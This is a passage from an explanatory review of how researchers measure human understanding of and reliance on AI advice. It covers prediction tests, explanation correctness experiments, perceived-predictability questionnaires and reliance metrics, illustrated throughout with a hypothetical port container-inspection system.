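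Partial credit revealed near misses that right-or-wrong scoring had hidden. On the second prediction, 62 per cent of participants chose a square that the AI ranked fourth, which earned them an A instead of a zero. But partial credit did little to separate the eight groups, which had received different combinations of explanations or none. Koujalgi and colleagues found no significant differences between groups with right-or-wrong scoring, and only one when they measured loss in rank. On the first prediction, a group given two kinds of explanation guessed worse squares than the others. When they rescored an older experiment with four possible actions, they again found no differences. They concede that some of the clustering is real, because some moves are easier to foresee than others.

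The port's system has only two recommendations, so it has no equivalent of a second-best square. Researchers could still measure loss in value if the system gave each recommendation a probability. If it gave "pass" 0.51 and "inspect" 0.49 for a container, an inspector who predicted "inspect" would have a loss of only 0.02. The prediction would be close by this measure, but the two recommendations would still lead to different actions on the quay.

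### Do more accurate explanations help people predict?

Developers who score explanations for faithfulness assume that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the AI better. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Gregor Baer and three co-authors tested this assumption by making explanations wrong by known amounts. They simulated the AI so they would know the true explanation.

Each case was a jagged, unlabelled curve to which the researchers had added either a peak, which made it Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. Random movement produced other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not tell by eye which one determined the class. The explanation was a coloured band over the stretch that determined the class, but participants had to work out for themselves that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. One group saw the band in the right place,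 while for the other groups the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped the right stretch.

All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw only one level of correctness. They practised predicting the AI's decisions on 20 curves, seeing the actual decision after each prediction, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would score 50 per cent on average.

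| Correctness of explanations | Participants | Mean accuracy | Share of the gap above chance closed | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 38% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 25% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 9% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100 per cent. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. Mean accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point gain. That range includes both no drop and a drop of ten points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions, which Baer and colleagues had chosen as the smallest drop that mattered.

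Going from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent, below which explanations stop helping. An equally simple reading is that the 70 per cent group was already close to guessing, so it had little accuracy left to lose.

The averages also hide large differences between participants. Of the 51 people given fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which someone guessing would do about 0.6 per cent of the time. Many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70 and 55 per cent groups, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Poorer explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the system. A port that tested its inspectors and looked only at an average of 69 per cent might not realise that some could predict the system well while others were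 guessing.

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 accurate predictors with perfect explanations, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. Conversely, 17 people in the 85 per cent group named the right rule, but only eight of them predicted at least 16 curves correctly.

Some of this may be noise, because an abstract curve is hard to put into words and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description even if the participant understood little. But a participant could also learn which shapes under the coloured band went with which class without forming a correct idea of the rule. That would be enough to predict the next curve, but it might not work if the AI were given a different kind of curve.

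Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a 70 per cent correct explanation is worse than none. The simulated AI was always right, so nobody had to predict an error.

### Complex systems that people can predict

Baer's participants struggled with a simple rule, but Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can predict far more complicated systems, including large language models, without being given any explanation. They argue that the complexity of the computation matters less than whether an algorithm's behaviour is "available, compact, and aligned".

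An algorithm is available if the concept behind it comes easily to mind. People looking at a social media feed think of likes and dates, but seldom of commas. An algorithm is compact if its behaviour fits a single idea. Ranking posts by likes is compact, but subtracting 20 times the retweets from the likes and dividing by the views is not. An algorithm is aligned if it applies the idea as the person would. A filter for toxic posts is misaligned for someone whose idea of toxic differs from the filter's, or if it often makes mistakes.

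Popowski and colleagues tested the theory on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms that ranked political posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, a task in which random guessing would be right half the time.

Participants predicted correctly 85 per cent of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 per cent of the time for the rest, which is 70 per cent and 8 per cent of the way from chance to perfect prediction. The least predictable algorithm that met all three conditions reached 79.6 per cent, while the most predictable of the others reached 61.6 per cent. An algorithm's complexity did not determine whether people could predict it. They could predict a language model's ratings of writing quality, but they did poorly with an algorithm that only counted first-person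 pronouns. Meeting one or two of the conditions gave no detectable advantage.

The alignment condition nearly assumes the result, because a person who knows which concept an algorithm uses and applies it just as the algorithm does will predict correctly almost by definition. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows when people can discover the concept from examples alone. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described the algorithm closely or exactly, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three conditions. Participants whose description was exactly right predicted correctly 97.5 per cent of the time.

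As in Baer's experiment, participants could predict well with a wrong mental model. About 8 per cent of them scored 80 per cent or more with an idea that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. Many people who saw a feed ranked by likes believed that replies, retweets or views also counted. This did not lower their scores, because all of these figures gave the same order for the pairs of posts in the test. Two people whose feed was ranked by first-person pronouns predicted almost perfectly by marking down posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old, a rule that worked only because of a coincidence in that collection of posts. A port inspector could similarly conclude that the system flags one shipping line, when it responds to a type of cargo that the line happens to carry. The inspector's predictions would be good until the line began to carry different cargo.

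The two experiments are compatible. Popowski and colleagues let participants use what they knew about social media, whereas Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves to keep prior knowledge out. In the theory's terms, a peak hidden among similar peaks is probably not an available concept. Popowski and colleagues' test was also easier in one respect, because each pair contained one post that the algorithm ranked very high and one that it ranked very low. It therefore didn't test borderline cases, where operators often need the most help.

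A system that meets all three conditions mostly recommends what the person using it would. An inspector could predict such a system by asking, "What would I recommend?" This would fail on the containers where the system's recommendation differs from the inspector's, including any that the system gets wrong and the inspector would have got right. Popowski and colleagues accept that detecting errors is a different task and often requires some knowledge of the algorithm's inner workings.

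### Predicting a mistake without noticing it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared the two abilities directly in an earlier set of experiments. In these, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. For some participants the model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and for others it used eight. Some could see how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the result. For nearly every apartment, the two models gave the same price, so the difference between the groups was how the researchers presented the models.

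In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would give, saw the model's price, and then made their own estimate. The error in a guess was its distance from the model's price. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model had the smallest errors. Those who saw all eight features and their weights predicted the model worst, so visible workings did not help by themselves.

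The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the odd layout, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not, although a person who understands the model ought to notice the problem. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the workings made no clear difference to how far participants departed from the model's price. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices produced the same pattern.

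Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that displaying the model's weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, some participants saw a note about the apartment's unusual layout, and for them seeing the model's workings was essentially no longer a disadvantage. People who saw the workings also corrected the model's mistakes better when they had priced all the apartments themselves before hearing about the model. The model was the same in both cases, and people apparently improved because their attention was directed to the apartment.

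Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict a "minimal requirement" because an explanation that cannot help people predict the system in a controlled test is unlikely to improve real decisions. Prediction tests are a reasonable way to screen out poor explanations, but the apartment experiments suggest that people can sometimes catch an error without being good at predicting the system. Participants who could not see the model's workings guessed its price less accurately than those who saw the simple two-feature model, but hiding the workings led to better corrections of its worst mistake.

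Attention may explain part of the difference between predicting and deciding. Participants in a prediction test have to think about the AI. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, note that people making real decisions can ignore it. They ran both kinds of test with the same pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged fat content, and the results differed. Participants who had to predict the AI preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while those making their own decisions preferred lists of ingredients.

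Before its system goes live, a port could still use a prediction test to find out which inspectors have learned how the system behaves, and whether a new explanation or an extra day of training helps them learn it. The test does not show whether they would overrule a bad recommendation. An inspector who has learned that the system flags containers whose weight doesn't match their cargo may correctly predict "pass" for one whose weight does match, and then follow the recommendation without noticing a broken seal.

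The port can make the test more informative by asking officers to predict both what the system will recommend for each container and whether that recommendation will be right. It should also report the results separately for the ten containers that the system gets wrong. The customs officer who assumes that the system is always right would score 90 per cent overall but zero on those ten.

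## Questionnaires and people's own accounts of what they understand

The port authority could ask its inspectors how well they can predict the system instead of testing them. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no archive of opened containers. It measures perceived predictability, which is how well people feel they can predict the system, and they can overestimate or underestimate their ability.

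### How researchers build a scale

If the authority asks only "How well can you predict the system?" and an inspector answers 6 out of 7, the inspector may mean that the system is consistent, or just that they like it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, point out that an improvised question may be a good one, but that there is no evidence of this unless somebody validates it. If researchers ask several questions about the same thing, they can at least check whether the answers rise and fall together.

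Schuff and colleagues built such a set of questions, known as a scale. They began by asking 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system, and most of them brought up predictability unprompted. After asking 20 more what it is like to feel able to predict one, they wrote 60 candidate statements. Six researchers rated the statements for relevance and clarity, and the revised list had 40. Then 25 online workers put the statements into their own words and explained their ratings. Some described a neutral opinion but had chosen 5 on the seven-point scale, so the researchers gave every point a verbal label. Twelve statements survived this stage, and a study of 200 people reduced them to six, two for each facet of predictability:

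- Epistemic predictability is the feeling of having seen enough of the system to predict it.
- Aleatory predictability is the feeling that the system itself behaves consistently.
- Effective predictability is the feeling of being able to say what the system will do, all things considered.

The first two names come from the theory of uncertainty. More observation reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty, which is due to chance. For example, someone who knows everything about a die still can't predict its next roll.

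A person's score is the average of the six ratings. To check that the statements belong together, researchers usually calculate Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, with k statements and an average correlation of r between them:

Alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is 6 and r is 0.804, so alpha is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A high alpha shows that the statements measure the same thing, but it doesn't show what that thing is, since six rewordings of "I like this system" would also produce a high alpha.

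Two hundred people rated a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Each person saw one of five versions, which differed in how many examples they showed and how consistent the outputs were. Ratings were about two points higher for the most predictable version than for the most random one, as they should be if the scale measures perceived predictability. Doubling the number of examples raised the average by half a point, a difference small enough that it could have been chance in a study of this size.

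The three facets were hard to distinguish because their scores correlated at between 0.88 and 0.90. People who felt they had seen enough also tended to find the system consistent. One of the two aleatory statements, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", seems to concern understanding more than randomness, which may have added to the overlap. Schuff and colleagues consider a single overall score justified, but keep the facets for cases where they should differ, such as when someone has operated an erratic system for a long time.

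### Feeling able to predict and predicting correctly

In a second study, Schuff and colleagues gave 200 people a working AI system that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It added up scores for individual words, so it made systematic mistakes. For example, it rated "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted its output for new sentences, half of which it got wrong, and then filled in the scale.

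The study had eight groups of 25 people. One group saw the examples with a heatmap that highlighted the important words, another saw them with a bar chart of the same information, and a third saw them with no explanation. Three more groups had the same materials and could also type in their own sentences. The last two groups received no explanations, and the researchers added randomness to the word scores, at a medium level for one group and a high level for the other.

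The format of the explanation changed how predictable the system felt. Among people who did not try their own sentences, ratings were about 0.3 points higher with heatmaps than with bar charts on the seven-point scale, after adjusting for factors such as trust. This advantage disappeared among people who tried their own sentences. It is less clear whether explanations made the system feel more predictable than no explanation did. Ratings were an estimated 0.22 points higher with heatmaps than with no explanation, and 0.08 points lower with bar charts. Neither difference was statistically clear, although the difference for bar charts was in a follow-up test in the same paper.

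Neither bar charts nor heatmaps detectably improved people's predictions. The estimated gains were 4 and 5 percentage points, respectively, but the margins of error included both no gain and a gain of about ten points.

Randomness had the opposite pattern. People became worse at predicting the system but did not feel any less able to predict it. The paper's coefficients imply that correct predictions fell by about 15 percentage points with medium randomness and 17 with high randomness. Perceived predictability rose by only about a tenth of a point, which is well within chance.

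Yet the same scale had detected randomness when the system sorted shapes. Schuff and colleagues suspect that prior opinions explain the difference. Participants had no opinion about whether an orange triangle belongs in class B, so they had to rely on what they had seen. People reading reviews could mistake their own opinion of whether a review was positive for knowledge of the system. The examples also included few repeated sentences, so participants had little chance to see the same input produce different outputs. A customs officer with firm opinions about cargo is more like the people reading reviews.

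Across all 200 participants, the correlation between how well people felt they could predict the system and how well they actually did was 0.05, close to zero. Schuff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the feeling predicts correctness, based on a statistical model that also accounts for trust, the time people took and other factors. In that model, people who felt more able to predict the system did somewhat better, while people who trusted it more did worse. The finding may help researchers who collect all these measures, but a port that collected only the ratings could not use them to identify the inspectors who predict well. Baer and colleagues also found only a weak link between ratings and accuracy in their experiment with curves.

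An older, broader scale, subjective information processing awareness (SIPA), was published by Schrills and co-workers in 2022. It has two questions each on how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. Schuff and colleagues regard it as well built, but wanted a scale devoted to predictability. In their second study, their scale correlated more strongly with trust than SIPA did (0.56 against 0.42), and only their scale helped to predict correctness in the model.

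But the two scales correlated at 0.856, a figure that measurement error in both scales lowers. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the scales' reliabilities (0.874 and 0.852), which gives 0.99. Participants seem to have made almost no distinction between finding the system predictable and finding it transparent and understandable.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

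In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how complex things work better than they do. When asked to explain a device such as a crossbow, people discover gaps in their knowledge and rate their understanding lower. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, describes the illusion as the gap between how people rate their ability to explain something and how they later rate the explanation they gave.

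The illusion is stronger for causes and mechanisms than for facts or procedures. People know at once when they can't name a capital city, but it is hard to say what a complete explanation of a machine would contain. People also tend to think they understand a system once they can name its parts. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* suggests that the illusion may also arise because people mistake access to knowledge for having it. An inspector who sees an on-screen explanation for every container could easily make both mistakes.

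*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of AI outputs create this illusion. Participants played private lenders using an AI system that estimated each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The system combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. A table showed 16 loan requests, with each fact shaded red if it raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 online without one.

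Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 1 meant they could name the facts the system used, and 7 meant they knew how much each value mattered and how the values interacted.

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
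| After writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explanations raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding, but after participants saw their test results, the ratings fell below their level before any explanation. Writing an account of the system clearly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 online. Taking the test did not lower ratings in either group, but after seeing their results, 67 per cent of the online participants and 45 per cent of the moderated ones reduced their rating.

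The test asked participants to predict the system's risk estimate for six borrowers and to pick the highest or lowest risk from two sets of three. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, while guessing would produce 1.86. These scores are about 16 and 13 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. They support Chromik and colleagues' conclusion that participants had overestimated their understanding, since participants had initially rated it above the middle of the scale. Lowering that rating after a poor score is still partly a sensible response to new information.

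The experiment does not show whether the explanations improved understanding, because nobody took the test before seeing them. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that additional explanation may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance. Chatbots' explanations of other subjects may have a similar effect. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, reports that such explanations increase the illusion of understanding, although the study concerns students' grasp of the topics rather than of the chatbot.

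Inspectors who fill in a questionnaire at the end of a training day will probably be at their most confident. A port would learn more by giving them a short prediction test and showing them the results before the questionnaire. Most participants in Chromik and colleagues' study said that going through the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding.

### Six things to measure

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues place questionnaires within a wider scheme. They suppose that good explanations satisfy users and help them form a better mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. A researcher who measures only satisfaction has to assume that the later steps follow, so the scheme has separate measures for six things.

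The first two are the goodness of an explanation and users' satisfaction with it. Both use nearly the same questions, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough. Independent researchers judge goodness from the explanation itself, whereas users rate satisfaction after working with the system. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), cautions that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

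Evidence for the satisfaction scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each question was essential, useful or unnecessary. On an index from −1 to 1, agreement averaged 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the 0.50 minimum in the guideline the paper cites. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that the scale relies on experts' judgement and does not suit untrained users.

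Curiosity is on the list because it leads people to seek explanations, and a long or confusing explanation can suppress it. Users can mark on a checklist why they wanted an explanation, with options such as wanting to know what the AI will do next or having been surprised by what it did. If inspectors at the port often chose "surprised" for refrigerated containers, engineers would know that the system handles those containers differently from how inspectors expect.

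*Measures for explainable AI* offers eight statements for measuring trust, including one that the tool's outputs are very predictable and another that the user can count on it to be correct all the time. An inspector who knows that the port's system is wrong about one container in ten should disagree with the second statement, so better understanding could lower the trust score. Hoffman and colleagues accept that mistrust can be justified, and recommend measuring trust repeatedly because a single strange error can destroy it.

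The sixth measure is the performance of the person and the system together. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish all these measures from metrics, meaning thresholds for what counts as good enough. A 90 per cent success rate might be poor for a surgeon who does routine wrist operations and superb for one who operates on spines. "Metrics come from policy," they write. If they are right, research alone will not supply the standard metrics that UNIDIR called for.

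### Drawing out a mental model

The remaining item is the mental model, which a rating can't reveal. Hoffman and colleagues collect methods from psychology and education for getting people to express what they believe about a system.

| Method | What the operator does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Talks through their reasoning while working | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
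| Retrospection | Explains their reasoning afterwards, perhaps while watching a replay | People overestimate their understanding |
| Card sorting | Groups concepts by similarity | Says little about processes |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the explanation closest to their own belief | People overestimate their understanding |
| Glitch detection | Looks for mistakes in an explanation | Researchers have to plant the mistakes |
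| Prediction | Predicts outputs and gives reasons | Reasons need interpreting, and the choice of cases needs justifying |
| Diagramming | Draws the system's parts and their connections | Can be slow |
| ShadowBox | Lists an explanation's good and bad points, then compares the list with an expert's | May not bring out the whole mental model |

Researchers can score many answers by breaking them into claims and counting how many also appear in an expert's account. In one paper's example, an explanation of cruise control contains six claims, so a person who states three of them scores 50 per cent. This score measures completeness, so any false beliefs the person adds do not lower it. It also requires an expert's account, which may not exist for a neural network.

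Different methods can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding. They therefore advise using more than one method and suggest that a representative group of 10 to 12 people is enough. If the quality of these people's mental models matches their performance, later studies could measure performance alone.

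For prediction tasks, they also recommend recording people's confidence in each answer and their reason for it. An inspector who predicts "inspect" for container 47 might say, "90 per cent sure, because the weight doesn't match." This takes a few seconds longer than giving only a prediction, and the researcher can check the confidence and the reason against the system's behaviour.

### The case for asking anyway

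Self-reports may still explain things that tests of ability cannot. Schuff and colleagues compare perceived predictability with a finding from education. Students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less, because the exercises were harder work. A university that looked only at exam results would not know why students disliked the classes that taught them more. Likewise, an inspector might predict the port's system well but feel lost and ignore it, and the problem would not show up in the test score.

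Hoffman and colleagues recount that doctors would not take the diagnoses of early medical AI programs on faith, which led to the first systems that explained themselves. They suggest that how readily people adopt a system may be the most powerful test of it, but acknowledge that many users will settle for shallow explanations. People may even prefer explanations that help them less.

Silva and colleagues provide some evidence that ratings are related to behaviour. They had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual assistant. The advice came with one of seven kinds of explanation or none. People who rated the assistant as more explainable also trusted it more and answered more questions correctly, though Schuff and colleagues describe the link with accuracy as modest. However, participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, before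 they gave their ratings, so some may have rated the assistant highly because they were doing well.

Schuff and colleagues also did not measure whether people who found the system predictable would follow its advice. They leave that question to later research, so their work does not test the plausible idea that finding a system predictable governs how operators use it.

The port could still use the ratings to decide what kind of help an inspector needs. An inspector who scores well on the prediction test but feels unable to predict the system may only need to see the test results. More training is needed when an inspector feels sure but scores badly, and the port would have judged that inspector ready if it had used only a questionnaire.

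## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

An inspector who can predict the recommendations of the port's system, or feels able to, may still accept a wrong one. To test for this, researchers have people make decisions with the system's advice and compare those decisions with the right answers. They look for appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

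### Deciding before and after the advice

An inspector who agrees with a right recommendation might have made the same decision alone, so counting agreements doesn't show whether the advice changed anything. Many researchers therefore ask participants to decide alone, then decide again after seeing the recommendation, perhaps with an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants did this for 15 students, judging whether each would graduate or drop out. The researchers didn't reveal the right answers during the task, because feedback could have changed how far participants trusted the AI.

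Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two rates for this design:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps their own right answer / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

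These are a switching rate and a holding rate. Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who scored 1 on both would take all the good advice and none of the bad.

Suppose the port tests two inspectors on the same 100 containers, and both make the same first decisions. Their first decision and the AI's recommendation are both right for 72 containers and both wrong for 2. The inspectors are wrong and the AI is right for 18, and the inspectors are right and the AI is wrong for 8. One inspector then always follows the AI's recommendation, while the other follows it selectively.

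| | Always follows | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Keeps own right answer | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Switching rate | 1 | 0.67 |
| Holding rate | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right final decisions | 72 + 18 + 0 = 90 | 72 + 12 + 6 = 90 |

Both inspectors finish with 90 right decisions, so final accuracy doesn't show the difference between them. The port would get the same decisions without the inspector who always follows the system. The selective inspector catches six of the system's ten errors but rejects six of its corrections. If those six errors would have let drugs through and the six rejected corrections only lead to needless searches, the port would much prefer the selective inspector.

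Schemmer and colleagues also work out when a person improves on the AI alone. The right answers the person saves must outnumber the good recommendations the person rejects:

Holding rate × 8 > (1 − switching rate) × 18

For the selective inspector, both sides equal 6. One more good decision would bring the total to 91. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so neither inspector meets their definition.

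A test of 100 containers gives only a rough estimate of the holding rate, because only eight of them count towards it. With six successes in eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 40 to 93 per cent. The better the system and the inspector are, the more containers the port needs to estimate the rates.

Asking for a first decision also changes the task, because people may stick to an answer they have already given. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the switching rate in their experiment, and they cite research in which deciding first made people less likely to accept bad advice. If inspectors at the port normally see the recommendation together with the manifest, the test could make them look more independent than they are in practice.

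Researchers can extend the design to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of its explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) presents the two at different stages of the same decision and concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found only 22 studies since 2018 that met its criteria for measuring appropriate reliance from behaviour. Twenty used a multi-step design, but the studies were based on three different views of what appropriate reliance is. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so most of this evidence comes from people unlike experienced operators, such as long-serving customs officers.

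### Whether prediction tests and ratings foretell decisions

Researchers use prediction tests and questionnaires partly because tests of real decisions are expensive. Buçinca and colleagues ran experiments with pictures of meals to check whether the cheaper methods would have led to the same conclusions. The simulated AI was right about a meal's fat content three times in four and explained its answers with either similar meals or lists of ingredients.

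In the prediction test, 183 people predicted the AI's answer correctly 64 per cent of the time, whether its explanations showed similar meals or ingredients. Another 102 people judged the meals themselves. They were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its recommendations and 74 per cent with recommendations and explanations. When the AI was wrong, those who saw similar meals gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who saw ingredients. This difference didn't appear in the prediction test, so a designer relying on that test would have concluded that the choice of explanation didn't matter.

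The ratings were misleading too. Among people making their own decisions, 65 per cent said they trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists, and most preferred the lists, even though they were worse at catching the AI's errors with them. People in the prediction test preferred the other kind of explanation, so a designer who followed their preference would have chosen the better one, but with only two kinds to compare, that could be luck. The experiments show that prediction tests and ratings can mislead designers, but they do not show how often this happens.

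Even the 74 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Anyone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 75 per cent.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction test had. The researchers suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more closely. Hoffman and colleagues recommend thinking aloud as one way to draw out a mental model, but it may change the behaviour that researchers want to observe.

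People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are a somewhat better guide to what they do. In an experiment in Sun's thesis, reported reliance had a correlation of 0.43 with following the AI's advice, so it accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation between participants. Reported reliance tended to be lower among participants who made more use of the underlying evidence and higher among those who made more use of the AI's explanations.

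### Why explanations can raise accuracy without improving judgement

Researchers had often reported that people make better decisions when shown explanations of an AI's recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that persuaded people to follow such an AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them recognise the AI's mistakes.

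The same thing could happen at the port. An inspector who tosses a coin to settle all 26 disagreements with the system will be right about 85 containers on average: the 72 on which both were right, half of the 18 on which only the system was right, and half of the 8 on which only the inspector was right. If a persuasive explanation leads the inspector to side with the system in a random 80 per cent of disagreements, the average rises to 88. The inspector has become more accurate without getting any better at telling good recommendations from bad.

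Bansal and colleagues removed this shortcut by choosing test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time.

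Adding an explanation of the recommended answer did not further improve accuracy, which was 88 per cent. The result was the same in the other two tasks, and explanations written by a person did no better than the AI's own. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommendation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

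Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its recommendation improved accuracy by about 5 per cent over showing its confidence alone. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

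The researchers also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but overall accuracy did not clearly improve, perhaps because someone who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result from 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the switching rate from 30 to 39 per cent. The holding rate fell from 72 to 69 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations didn't just make people follow the AI indiscriminately, since that would also have reduced the holding rate significantly. But their figures are too imprecise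 to establish this, because the margin of error on the change in the holding rate includes a fall of about ten points, as large as the rise in the switching rate.

More recent experiments also give little sign that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the AI's correctness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But they made no clear difference to how often people corrected the AI's mistakes (37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without). The paper warns against taking the increase in appropriate reliance as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

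*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of earlier experiments, argues that if explanations mainly produce blind trust, it is naive to believe that the person receiving them is providing meaningful oversight. At a port, an explanation that points to a broken seal gives the inspector something to look at, whereas one that says the shipper's name contributed 30 per cent to the score does not.

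### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. It compared different tasks using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Together they did better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

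In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that AI agents produce automatically and can repeat as new studies appear. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

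The two rows use different baselines. If the system's help raised the port's inspectors from 80 right decisions to 86, that would count as a success in the top row, but as a failure in the bottom row because the system alone gets 90.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone, so the bottom row is based on much less evidence. Results also varied so much between experiments that neither average would be a good forecast for a particular port. The team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and calls this a sanity check.

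The analyses' findings on explanations appear to conflict. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, report that explanations made no significant difference to decisions in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. But that comparison doesn't account for how well the AI performs alone, so the extra improvement could come from people following a good system more often. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the link between explanations and greater improvement as a hypothesis to test.

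### Separating too much reliance from misplaced reliance

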